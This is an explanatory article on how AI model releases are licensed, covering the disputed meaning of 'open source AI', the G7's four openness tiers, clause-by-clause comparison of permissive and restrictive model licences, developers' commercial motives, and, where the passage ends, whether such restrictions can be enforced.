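# Open and restrictive licensing of AI models as a question of governance

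## What an AI release contains and what "open" means

The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model can let other people use it in two broad ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and sell access through a website or a programming interface, as Anthropic does with Claude. Or it can publish files that anyone may download and run, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model and Meta did with its Llama series. Published files come with a licence, a legal text that sets out what recipients may do with them. Some licences allow nearly everything, while others prohibit certain uses or exclude certain countries or very large companies.

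Newspapers, legislators and developers tend to call any downloadable model "open" or "open source". "Open source" has had a fairly exact meaning in software since 1998, but its meaning in AI is still disputed. Two models with the same label can differ in which files the developer published and in what the licence permits. These differences affect who can use a model and who can find out how it works, which is why governments have started to take an interest in the terms.

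### The parts of a release

A large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this is usually done. The developer trains the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly scraped from the internet, then on a much smaller set of high-quality examples, and finally adjusts it using people's preferences among its answers. The weights hold what the model learned, including grammar, facts and writing style. For a large model, they can take up several hundred gigabytes, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from the newsletter aicentral.

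Running a model requires both its weights and deployment code, also called inference code, which defines the structure of the calculation, feeds in the user's text and computes the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next. A recipient who has both can run the model on their own machines, keep private documents off other people's servers, and continue using the same version after the developer retires it. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on new data to change what it does. According to aicentral, fine-tuning for a specialised task takes hours on a single high-end graphics chip with techniques that adjust only a small set of extra numbers.

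The recipient cannot learn from those two files how the model was made. Some of that information is in the training code, which includes the scripts that cleaned and filtered the raw text, the program that ran the training, and all the settings. Another team can use this code to check the developer's results, repeat the procedure on different data, or improve it.

If a developer releases the training data, outsiders can search it for copyrighted books, personal information, or exam questions that later turned up in a test of the model's ability. With enough computing power, they can also retrain the model without the material they object to. Training data is the component developers are least willing to release. Mistral, a French company, told users of its downloadable Mistral 7B that it could not share details of its datasets because the field was too competitive. *Untangling AI Openness*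 (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) reports that refusal and cites the copyright suits against OpenAI as another reason not to disclose training data. It adds that even a published dataset may reveal less than it seems to, because developers often filter data with other models that outsiders cannot inspect.

Nobel and colleagues count eight components in all, including the chips and electricity, the hidden instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's text, the safety filters and usage logs, the applications built on top, and the human labour. All of these affect what a person can do with a model, but the dispute over the word "open" has mostly been about weights, code and data.

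### Why the software freedoms do not carry over simply

Open source grew out of the free software movement of the 1980s, whose founders held that anyone with a program should be free to use, study, change and share it. The movement states, in wording reproduced by FOSS Force, that studying a program and distributing changed versions require access to the source code.

Source code is the text that programmers write, which a computer translates into machine instructions. Someone who has only the instructions can run and copy the program but will struggle to read or alter it. So the movement could ask for one thing, the source code, under a licence that permits all four activities. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, keeps a list of licences that qualify. The list includes permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which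 allow any use, change and redistribution as long as notices stay in place.

Training produces a model's weights, and no single file in an AI release serves as source code. Weights resemble a compiled program in that a person cannot read them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) treats them as the finished artefact, whereas "source" once meant the complete blueprint. But weights are much easier to change than a compiled program, because fine-tuning works on them directly and doesn't need the original training data.

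Studying and changing a program go together in software, but a hobbyist can change how an AI model such as Llama behaves without learning anything about why it behaved as it did before. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that studying a model means understanding its data or training procedure, so access to the weights alone is not enough for the freedom to study.

AI models are also harder to rebuild than conventional software. A programmer can compile a program from its source code on a laptop, but repeating the training of a leading model takes a data centre. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that even a system's creators find training hard to replicate reliably. Developers also often have no right to share the training data, because the text or images belong to other people.

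### The 2024 definition and the dispute over data

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition keeps the four freedoms, which people can exercise for any purpose and without asking permission, and lists what a developer must release to make this possible. The developer must provide the weights and other parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and what the Initiative calls data information. The developer does not have to release the training data, but must describe them in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and it must list the sources of any data that are public or for sale.

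The Open Source Initiative's answers to questions about its definition are a little stricter than the definition itself. In them, the Initiative sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to get public data, which others can inspect online, and obtainable data, which a third party can provide, perhaps for a fee. They must describe unshareable data, such as patient records, in detail. The definition requires only descriptions and listings, even where nothing prevents a developer from sharing the data.

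Objections came within days. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free software charity, Bradley Kühn (2024) argued that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind a system without access to the data. Kühn also criticized how the Initiative had reached its decision. The Initiative had seen no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, and Kühn thought this reasoning gave too much weight to companies that stood to profit from the label. In slides for FOSDEM, a conference of free software developers, the Free Software Foundation similarly argued that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it. In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a member of the volunteer project that produces the Debian operating system, proposed that the project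 refuse to treat models without their original training data as free software. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records that eight members seconded the proposal before Zhou withdrew it.

The Open Source Initiative argues that requiring developers to release all training data would shut open source AI out of fields such as medicine, where data cannot lawfully be shared. It would also confine open source AI to a small niche of models trained only on open data, while closed models could also train on data that cannot be shared. Laws that let a developer train on copyrighted text often forbid redistributing it, the public domain varies from country to country, and much Indigenous knowledge has separate protections. The volunteers who helped draft the Initiative's definition also reported that the code for training and data processing mattered more than the data when modifying a system.

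Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) largely accepts that open datasets are too small and too uniform to train large models, and that almost every open project depends on scraped web pages. But it reports the view of open data advocates that a stricter rule would have encouraged more developers to share. The policy group describes a choice between a stronger, narrower standard and a weaker, broader one, and thinks the Initiative could have avoided much of the trouble by keeping the name "open source" for systems that include their data.

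The Initiative has the better argument about the freedom to modify a model, since people mostly do that by fine-tuning, which doesn't require the original data. But the critics have the stronger case on the freedom to study one, because the description of the data comes from the developer, and an outsider who wanted to test it by building an equivalent system would have to pay for a full training run.

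Ordinary users seem to side with the Initiative by default. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own hardware. It found that members knew the data was missing but mostly didn't mind, because they could never afford to retrain a large model. They judged openness by whether they could use the weights. This is some evidence about what users want, but it matters less for an auditor or a court, which may need the data for a single case.

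Kühn was unsure whether publishing all the data was the only way to respect users' rights. He expected the question to take at least a decade to settle and wanted the Initiative to call its text "recommendations" in the meantime. Nearly two years later, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) still described the disagreement as unresolved.

### The four tiers of the G7

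On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital ministers approved a *Vision on AI Openness* in Paris, which staff of the Open Source Initiative (2026) helped draft over three months. The *Vision* (G7, 2026) sorts models released free of charge into four tiers, based on which files the developer publishes and whether the licence restricts use. The ministers named no models, so the examples below are based on what developers have released.

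| Tier | Files published | Licence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, deployment code, training code and all training data | Open source | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |
| Open Source AI | Weights, deployment code, training code, and training data or a detailed account of any data that the developer cannot share | Open source | T5 (Google), tentatively |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and deployment code | Open source | DeepSeek-R1 |
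| Weights Available AI | Weights and deployment code | Restricts use, for example by purpose, place or commercial activity | Llama 3.1 (Meta) |

T5, an older Google text model, could belong a tier higher or lower, depending on how one judges its data. Volunteers testing the Open Source Initiative's definition in 2024 passed T5, OLMo and three other models, but the Initiative did not mean those results as certificates. The G7's rule on data is also stricter. A developer may withhold data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and must publish the rest. A medical model trained on confidential records, with everything else published, would be a clear example of this tier.

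Examples of the lower two tiers are easier to find. DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek a separate agreement, and an attached policy forbids certain uses. Llama is weights-available under the G7's terms, but TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026) notes that many people call any model they can host themselves "open weight", whatever its licence.

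A ranking from most to least open also obscures the different ways a model can be open. BLOOM, a language model from the research collaboration BigScience, would probably have passed the Open Source Initiative's 2024 trial if its legal terms had been different. Those terms put it in the bottom tier of the G7's ranking, below DeepSeek-R1, even though outsiders can find out far more about how BigScience made BLOOM. That order may suit someone choosing a model for a product, but a researcher would probably reverse it.

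The ministers called the document a non-binding reference that does not affect national or international rules, so the European Union's AI Act keeps its own legal test of openness. The G7 still asks anyone who describes an AI as "open" to state at least which components are available and whether restrictions apply.

*The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, classified a sample of 68 current models in the week the G7 text appeared. Of these, 28 were closed. Anyone could download the other 40, half of which were open-weights models and half weights-available. None met the terms of either open source tier. A few came close. IBM had published detailed documentation of its training but not the code, and DeepSeek had released some training code but not the full pipeline.

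RedMonk chose its sample for relevance to the market and left out OLMo and Pythia, another model published with its data, because they were not especially competitive. The count of zero therefore applies to the leading models, and fully open models do exist. The even split between licences seems less likely to be an accident of sampling, because the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) gives the same proportion for a different list. Five of the ten most-used models in a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, carry a licence the Initiative has approved.

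RedMonk concludes that "open weights" will become the standard term and that "open source" may go back to describing code. The firm would welcome this change because companies could then advertise what they share without weakening the meaning of "open source."

### Open-washing

The ministers hoped that clearer labels would discourage open-washing, the practice of presenting a model as more open than it is. Critics use the term for different complaints. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) applies it to developers who call a model "open source" when its licence is restrictive. Others apply it to developers who release the weights under a genuine open source licence but keep the data and training code private. Open Future reports that some open data advocates consider the Open Source Initiative's definition a form of open-washing, because it suggests that AI can be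 open when its data are not.

The complaints need different remedies. A misleading claim about the licence is easy to expose because anyone can read Meta's terms and see that they restrict use. Missing files are harder to call deceptive when the developer has listed what it published, and the members of r/LocalLLaMA were not deceived. Nobel and colleagues worry more about the public and policymakers, since a company wrongly seen as open can gain a better reputation and sometimes lighter regulation.

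### Two comparisons and three questions

People who ask whether a model is open may be asking about its files or its licence. The question about files is whether anyone outside the company can download the weights. The licence question arises only for downloadable models, and is whether the developer permits any use, as DeepSeek does with R1, or restricts some uses, as Meta does with Llama. According to Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* (2026), a French catalogue dated 2 November 2026 listed 648 language models, of which 310 were downloadable, 241 were closed, and the rest had unclear status.

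Scientists can inspect a downloadable model much more closely than a closed one. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, puts it through a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may involve several models and extra processing before and after them. A scientist who has a model's weights, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and code can see all the probabilities the model computes for any input.

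Confusing the two comparisons leads to bad arguments. A clinic that runs Llama on its own servers can keep patient records in the building because it has the weights, and a model under the MIT licence would give it the same benefit. Its experience is therefore a reason to prefer downloadable models to closed ones, but not a reason to prefer permissive licences. A start-up that avoids Llama because its lawyers dislike Meta's terms objects to the licence, and moving to a closed model would only replace those terms with a service contract.

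Within either comparison, one can judge a release by its accessibility, inclusiveness and collaboration. These criteria overlap with Nobel and colleagues' definition of openness as the degree to which components are transparent, accessible to outsiders and inclusive of diverse contributors. Accessibility concerns whether people can in practice obtain, afford and run the model. Inclusiveness concerns who has a say in the terms and the process, and whether either leaves out particular people, places or languages. Collaboration depends on whether outsiders can study, improve and combine models, and share the results.

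DeepSeek-R1 is open in some respects but not in others. Anyone may download it for free, but few people own the hardware needed to run the full model. The licence excludes nobody, yet DeepSeek alone chose the data and the training, and Smith and colleagues cite users who found that the model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Outsiders may modify R1, redistribute it and train other models on its outputs. But without the data and the full training code, they are in the position that the Open Source Initiative describes in IT-Online's *What is Open Weights?* (2026), where the community can offer superficial fine-tuning but not deeper improvements.

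## What licences allow and forbid, clause by clause

The MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for R1, is less than 200 words long. It contains only the permission, the duty to keep the notices, and a disclaimer of warranty and liability. Several of the restrictive licences that Chinese developers wrote in 2026 begin with the same permission, almost word for word, and then add conditions.

### Permissive licences and lawsuits

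The MIT licence dates from the 1980s and doesn't mention patents, while Apache 2.0, the other common permissive licence, covers them explicitly. Anyone who contributes to a work under Apache 2.0 also licenses any of their patents needed to use the contribution. A recipient who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses that patent licence. Suppose a chip company runs an Apache-licensed model and then sues the developer, claiming that the model infringes a patent on compressing weights. The chip company may still copy the model, but the developer can now countersue over its own patents. Apache 2.0 also requires distributors to state which files they changed and to pass on any notice file the developer included.

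Both licences were written for software, but a model release also contains weights and sometimes data. These may fall under copyright, Europe's database right, trade secret law, or none of them. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports large open source projects, therefore published a licence for the whole release in 2025, called OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights). Version 1.1 came out in May 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW for Open-Source Review*. That August, Dolan (2026) wrote *For Approval* on the foundation's behalf, asking the Open Source Initiative to approve OpenMDW. Dolan explained that academic researchers had found it hard to work out which licence belonged on which part of a release. OpenMDW gives one permission for everything, and its only condition on redistribution is that the licence text and notices stay in place.

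It also has a clause about lawsuits that goes further than Apache's. Anyone who sues over a claim that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses all their rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. Version 1.0 covered only patents, and Dolan says the foundation added copyright after feedback from corporate legal teams. The addition matters because many disputes about AI concern copyright. If a newspaper sued Nvidia, claiming that the weights of an Nvidia model under OpenMDW contained its articles, the newspaper would lose its permission to run that model. A claim that Nvidia broke the law only by copying the articles during training might not trigger the clause, since the wording is about whether the released materials infringe.

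The clause applies to anyone who will "file, maintain, or voluntarily participate in" such a suit, whereas the Apache 2.0 clause applies to a party that institutes litigation. In the Initiative's mailing-list discussion, also titled *For Approval*, one participant objected that witnesses, jurors and the whole defence also participate in lawsuits. The word "voluntarily" excludes witnesses under a court order and jurors. It is less clear whether the clause covers a paid expert, or a trade association that files a brief in support of the newspaper.

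OpenMDW explicitly places no conditions on what people do with a model's outputs. MIT and Apache 2.0 don't restrict outputs either, but they don't mention them. *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* presents the explicit wording as one of the licence's main features. However, recipients alone are responsible for clearing any rights that other people hold in the material, because the developer can license only what it owns. Dolan lists 19 Nvidia models that use version 1.1, along with models from the American companies Arcee AI and Poolside.

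To count as open source, a licence must not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. Dolan said that OpenMDW meets both requirements. Most of the clauses below fail at least one.

### Lists of forbidden uses

The licence for M3, a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, prohibits five uses. Users may not generate content that the law prohibits, support "any military purpose", exploit or harm minors, spread falsehoods with intent to cause harm, or promote discrimination, nor may they "allow others to use" the model for these things. Part of the list repeats the law, but it means that someone who uses M3 illegally also breaches the licence, so MiniMax has its own complaint alongside the state's. The military ban, by contrast, prohibits lawful work, including that of an army hospital.

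Meta keeps its list of prohibited uses in a separate document. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes an acceptable-use policy on the company's website part of the agreement, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) gives a web address for the most recent copy. A company that downloaded the weights two years ago may not know which version applies to it. MiniMax puts its list in the same file as the licence. Either developer can exempt whomever it likes. Meta's policy barred military uses, but in November 2024 the company announced that it was making Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors.

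Use restrictions are hard to extend to everyone who later receives a model. Suppose a laboratory releases a model, a second company fine-tunes it, and a third builds the result into an app. The laboratory has no contract with the people who use the app. The OpenRAIL family of licences (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License) therefore requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, to include the same use restrictions in their own terms as enforceable provisions. BigScience released BLOOM under an early licence of this kind in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under another later that year. Copyleft software licences such as the GPL also bind later recipients, but they do so to preserve freedoms rather than to prohibit uses. OpenRAIL lets the other terms vary, so the app company may charge for its product and keep its code private.

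The BLOOM list prohibits using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. The prohibition is well meant, but it rules out some of the more useful things a clinic might do with a language model.

Restrictions can also conflict with other licences. The GPL, for example, forbids distributors to add restrictions of their own. After MiniMax released M2.7 in April 2026, a commenter on the model-sharing site Hugging Face argued that the licence's ban on military use made the model useless for contributing to most free software projects. This is true only if the ban also applies to code that M2.7 writes for someone else's program. The licence doesn't say that it does, but its definition of commercial use includes paid products that "rely on" the model, and the first question in the discussion was whether writing a commercial application with M2.7 needed permission.

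### User and revenue thresholds

The best-known threshold is the 700 million monthly users in Meta's Llama licences. It is measured by the users of a company and its affiliates in the month before the model came out, so a company that was below the limit then can grow past it and keep using that version. An earlier MiniMax licence copied this design with a limit of 100 million.

Most of the thresholds in 2026 licences are amounts of money, and several apply only to particular lines of business. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July under a licence that requires a separate agreement from large companies that offer "Model as a Service". The licence defines this as giving third parties access to a model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition covers a company that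 sells access to K3 by the token, but not one that only relays requests to another host, or one whose product uses the model only to power "specific features or harnesses". A tool that summarises contracts would fall under this last exemption, but a general chatbot is harder to place because it is a product for end users that lets them type in anything they like.

A company in that business needs the agreement once it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, including revenue unrelated to AI. The condition covers using K3 for "any commercial purpose", not only hosting it, so a cloud company that rents out other developers' models must sign before it uses K3 even as a feature of an online shop.

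Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, also restricts use by type of product. Its licence for Qwen3.8-Max sets the revenue threshold at $50 million and also covers "AI work assistants", according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0*. The later Qwen Community License 1.0, which covers the experimental Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, defines these as independent products designed mainly for coding or office work, and gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Translation tools and shopping assistants don't count. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, interprets the Qwen3.8-Max terms as a way to stop others from using Alibaba's best weights to compete with Qoder without paying. The wording supports that reading, since the exceptions cover nearly everyone except Alibaba's competitors. The Flash-Next licence has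 no revenue threshold, so even a two-person start-up selling a coding assistant needs permission.

MiniMax's M2.7 licence prohibited any commercial use without the company's prior written authorisation. The M3 licence, which followed two months later, requires authorisation only if the products and services that use the model bring in more than $20 million a year. Below that threshold, a business sends MiniMax one email instead.

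| Model | Who needs the developer's agreement | What counts towards the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | All users of the company and its affiliates, in the month before release |
| Kimi K3 | Model-as-a-service companies above $20 million in any 12 months | All revenue of the company and its affiliates |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Model-as-a-service and work-assistant companies above $50 million in any 12 months | All revenue of the company and its affiliates |
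| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | All model-as-a-service and work-assistant companies | No threshold |
| MiniMax M2.7 | All commercial users | No threshold |
| MiniMax M3 | Commercial users above $20 million a year | Revenue of the products that use M3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Model-as-a-service companies above $10 billion in any 12 months, which must pass a security review | All revenue of the company and its affiliates |
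| Muse Spark Open | Companies above $20 million a month | Revenue of the entire business |

The last row is Meta's, from October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes the licence as a collection of nearly every restrictive term developers had used in the previous few years. Meta and Moonshot both use a figure of $20 million, but Meta's is monthly, which comes to $240 million a year.

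The word "affiliates" is unclear in several of these licences. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, point out that the GLM-5.3 licence doesn't define it in English, while the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines. Moonshot's K3 licence doesn't define it either. For a start-up partly owned by a large technology company, the definition could determine whether it needs an agreement from its first day or only years later.

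Some licences sort users by place. MiniMax's for its video model H3 excludes the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

### Names on the product

All the licences discussed so far require distributors to keep a notice in the files, where few customers will see it. Some licences also require the product to display the model's name. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one change, which required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to show "Kimi K2" prominently in its interface (quoted in Willison, 2026). The K3 licence keeps this requirement but uses the new model's name. The Indian Express notes that companies that usually hide which model they use would have to disclose it.

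MiniMax's attribution requirement applies to all commercial users of M3, however small, but is easier to satisfy because the words "Built with MiniMax M3" can go on a website, an about page, a blog post or in the product's documentation. Meta requires "Built with Muse" on products that use Muse Spark Open. According to Lambert, almost nobody complied with the similar requirements for Llama and Kimi.

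A requirement to display a model's name is easy to meet. It gives customers information they might want and gives the developer free advertising. But Moonshot will waive the requirement for companies that get K3 through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners". A company with 200 million users must display the name if it runs K3 on its own machines, but not if it rents the model from a certified partner. This gives large companies a reason to choose hosts that have a deal with Moonshot.

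### Outputs and rival models

An early MiniMax licence forbids using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". Meta had the same rule for Llama 2 and Llama 3. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama".

The clause protects a developer from competitors who would use its model as a cheap source of training examples. But outputs can be passed on to people who never saw the licence. A student who publishes a set of 50,000 questions answered by a restricted model may have accepted the licence, while a company that downloads the set a year later may not know it exists. The problem has returned with Muse Spark Open. Lambert writes that its conditions also apply to outputs, which makes it legally uncertain whether anyone can safely use the model to generate training data.

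Kimi K3's licence contains no such ban. It mentions outputs only in its disclaimer and in its definition of internal use, under which use stops being internal once outputs reach third parties. The licence covers "derivative works" but leaves unclear whether a model trained on K3's outputs would be one. MIT-licensed models avoid most of this uncertainty, which is a practical reason to choose them for making training data, however the separate dispute over distillation from closed American models is resolved.

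### Z.ai's security review

Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in late August 2026 with one added condition. Brand and Lambert reproduce the clause, under which model-as-a-service companies whose group revenue exceeds "10 billion US dollars" "must pass Z.AI's security review" before using the model commercially. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian firm noze, which read the licence file on 2 September, gives the same figure, though it is so much higher than any other developer's that it looks like a mistake. Z.ai would "reasonably" determine the scope and method of the review.

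The licence works like MIT for nearly everyone, as noze observes. It still isn't open source, because one class of user depends on the developer's discretion. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at about the same time under the plain MIT licence.

The security review clause makes more sense as a way to get the largest cloud companies to talk to Z.ai than as a safety measure. There is some safety reason for a review, since GLM-5.3 more than tripled its predecessor's results at exploiting software flaws. But the few companies that earn more than $10 billion and rent out models already have large security departments, and a small host with lax checks on its customers would seem the greater risk. Z.ai may also worry about how the large companies would protect its model or present it to their customers.

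### What a closed model's terms add

For comparison, Anthropic's commercial terms for its Claude service, as they stood in 2025, gave customers ownership of the outputs but forbade them to use the service to build a competing product or train a competing model. Customers also could not resell access without Anthropic's approval, whatever their revenue. Kimi K3's licence, by contrast, lets a host with $5 million in revenue rent the model to the public at any price and owe Moonshot nothing. Dolan says commercial model providers commonly restrict outputs, and gives this as a reason why OpenMDW explicitly leaves outputs unrestricted.

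The larger difference is the supplier's continuing control. Anthropic can suspend an account, change its prices or retire a model. Moonshot has already released the weights, so it has to rely on the law if it objects to what a host does. Even the strictest licence in the table therefore gives users a kind of independence from the supplier that customers of a closed model don't have.

### Three users under three licences

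Small differences in wording determine who has to negotiate. Huxiu compares how the K3 licence applies to a start-up that earns $19 million a year, all from hosting models, and to a cloud company with revenue in the billions that has only just begun to host them. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers is a useful third case.

| User | MIT | Kimi K3 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up earning $19 million a year from model-as-a-service | No agreement | No agreement yet | One email and a "Built with" label |
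| Large cloud company, new to model-as-a-service | No agreement | Agreement before any commercial use | One email and a label, until its M3 products pass $20 million a year |
| Hospital running the model internally | No agreement | No agreement | Depends on whether its use is commercial |

Under MIT, all three keep the notices in any copies they make and have no other duties.

K3's licence terms are generous to the start-up at first. It is in the business that the licence regulates, but its total revenue is below the $20 million threshold. If its revenue grows by 6%, it will have to reach an agreement with Moonshot. By then its customers may depend on K3, which would weaken its bargaining position. The cloud company must sign an agreement before it has earned anything from K3, because Moonshot counts the whole group's revenue.

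M3's licence nearly reverses this. The cloud company can start with an email and a label, since a new product has no revenue, and the start-up does the same. If M3 is only one of several models it hosts, the start-up might grow to several times its present size without needing authorisation. That depends on what counts as a product. If a host sells access to thirty models through one subscription, MiniMax could argue that the whole subscription is a service that uses M3.

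The hospital is the furthest from the business that any of these developers want to control. Under K3's licence it needs no agreement, because it doesn't rent out a model. The licence also exempts internal use, but the exemption is narrower than it sounds, because a letter drafted by K3 reaches a third party once a doctor sends it to a patient. Even then, the hospital isn't a model-as-a-service company, and the only duty that might apply is to display K3's name if the service takes in more than $20 million a month.

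M3's licence has no exemption for internal use, so the hospital has to determine whether its use is "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". For a public hospital that treats patients free of charge, it probably is not. A private hospital that charges for care and relies on M3 to prepare diagnoses is arguably selling a service that uses the model. If that service brings in more than $20 million a year, the hospital needs written authorisation, although the new cloud company does not. MiniMax probably did not intend this, but the hospital's lawyers have to follow the licence's wording.

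### Why developers tightened their terms in 2026

In 2025 Chinese developers had moved in the other direction. Brand and Lambert recall that DeepSeek used a custom licence for V3, then switched to MIT with R1, and that many Chinese developers followed with MIT or Apache 2.0. By September 2026 they saw a reversal, with Google and Meta adopting Apache 2.0 while the leading Chinese companies grew more restrictive. This contrast between countries lasted about a month, until Meta released Muse Spark Open. Model size explains the pattern better than nationality. Alibaba restricted Qwen3.8-Max but released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. A permissive licence on the smaller model attracts developers to the family, while the company may be able to make money from the flagship.

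Companies such as Together and Fireworks in the United States and SiliconFlow in China earn much of their revenue by hosting models that others trained. Huxiu points out that customers now buy far more tokens because coding tools and AI agents work through long tasks in many steps. A developer that pays to train a model and publishes its weights then competes with hosts that bore none of the training cost.

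Moonshot had other reasons to target hosts. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and policy, says that the company was short of computing power and had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch, so it needed other companies to serve the demand. It also needed the attention that open releases bring, because its first model had been closed and had found few users. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few customers to run a model that large themselves. Most people who want K3 will therefore use it through a host, so a clause aimed at hosts covers most of the revenue without affecting researchers and private users.

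The number of hosts the clause covers depends on the country. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of tokens, took in only about $7.7 million in 2025. In China, the thresholds affect few companies other than the cloud divisions of groups such as Alibaba and Baidu.

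The clause has brought Moonshot some agreements. The head of DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed a paid agreement that includes deployment help and early access to the next model. Chinasoft, a Chinese IT firm, announced a revenue-sharing deal. Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, seeking up to 30% of their K3-related revenue. Huxiu, which gathers these reports, concludes that the licences have so far created opportunities to bargain but not significant income. The licences also have a drawback for a Chinese developer. Interconnected argues that American officials would find it easier to block a contract with Moonshot than the download of a public file.

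MiniMax gave a different reason for its ban on commercial use. Ryan Lee, who manages its developer relations, pointed users in the M2.7 discussion to a post on X. One user replied by quoting the company's complaint that some hosts had served badly compressed or misconfigured copies of its models, or had substituted something else, and that customers had blamed MiniMax. Several users replied that trademark law was the right way to deal with this. MiniMax could let anyone run the weights and reserve its name for hosts that met a quality standard. That would have dealt with the careless hosts, which suggests that they weren't the only reason for the ban.

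Lee also said that some colleagues had opposed publishing M2.7 at all, and that the licence was the best outcome he could get. If he was right, the only alternative to a restricted release was no release, and the MIT licence that users compared the terms with was never an option. MiniMax relaxed the terms soon after users complained, perhaps in response. When M3 came out, one user thanked the company for listening.

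DeepSeek found another way to earn money from an open model. On 13 August 2026, it released new weights for V4-Pro under the MIT licence and raised the price of its own service. The peak-hour price of a million output tokens rose from 6 yuan to 27. The licence allows any company to host V4-Pro and charge less than DeepSeek, but according to leaked notes from an investor meeting, its founder Liang Wenfeng believed that no outsider could match its costs. A developer with the lowest costs doesn't need a restrictive licence to keep competitors from undercutting it. But as Huxiu observes, the price rise widened the margin for competitors, so it also tested whether Liang was right.

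Z.ai's accounts suggest that DeepSeek's approach can work. Z.ai raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and use of its service grew by 400%. Nearly three quarters of its 2025 revenue came from installing models on customers' own premises, a business that benefits when many engineers already know the free version. The $10 billion clause in GLM-5.3 therefore looks like a small departure from a permissive strategy that was working.

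Software companies had been through the same conflict. Cloud providers were selling MongoDB's free database as a service, so in 2018 MongoDB changed its licence to require anyone who did this to publish the code of their entire service. In 2021 Elastic, which makes a search engine, replaced its Apache 2.0 licence with terms that barred others from selling the program as a managed service. Both companies, like the AI developers after them, aimed their restrictions at hosts and left ordinary users mostly unaffected.

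When Elastic changed its licence, Amazon took the last Apache-licensed version and developed it independently as OpenSearch, which it could do because it had the source code and enough programmers. A host that dislikes the GLM-5.3 licence can likewise keep serving and fine-tuning GLM-5.2 under MIT. But to build a successor that keeps up with Z.ai's models, it would need the training data and a very large amount of computing power. Nobody can withdraw the permission to use the older weights, but that permission loses much of its commercial value as newer models improve on them.

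## Whether licence restrictions can be enforced

No court appears to have enforced any of these clauses against someone who downloaded a model's weights. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) found that developers had suspended some accounts on their own services but had never sued for damages or an injunction over their terms of use. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think the developers had good reason not to sue, because their case is weak under American law.

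### Copyright in weights

A software licence can be enforced because the programmer owns the copyright in the code. Copying the code without permission is infringement, and only the licence gives permission, so someone who ignores its conditions has no right to copy, whether or not they ever agreed to them. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning for open source licences in 2008. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar 2023 decision from Milan, in which a company broke the terms of a permissive licence, lost its rights under it, and so infringed copyright each time it sold the software.

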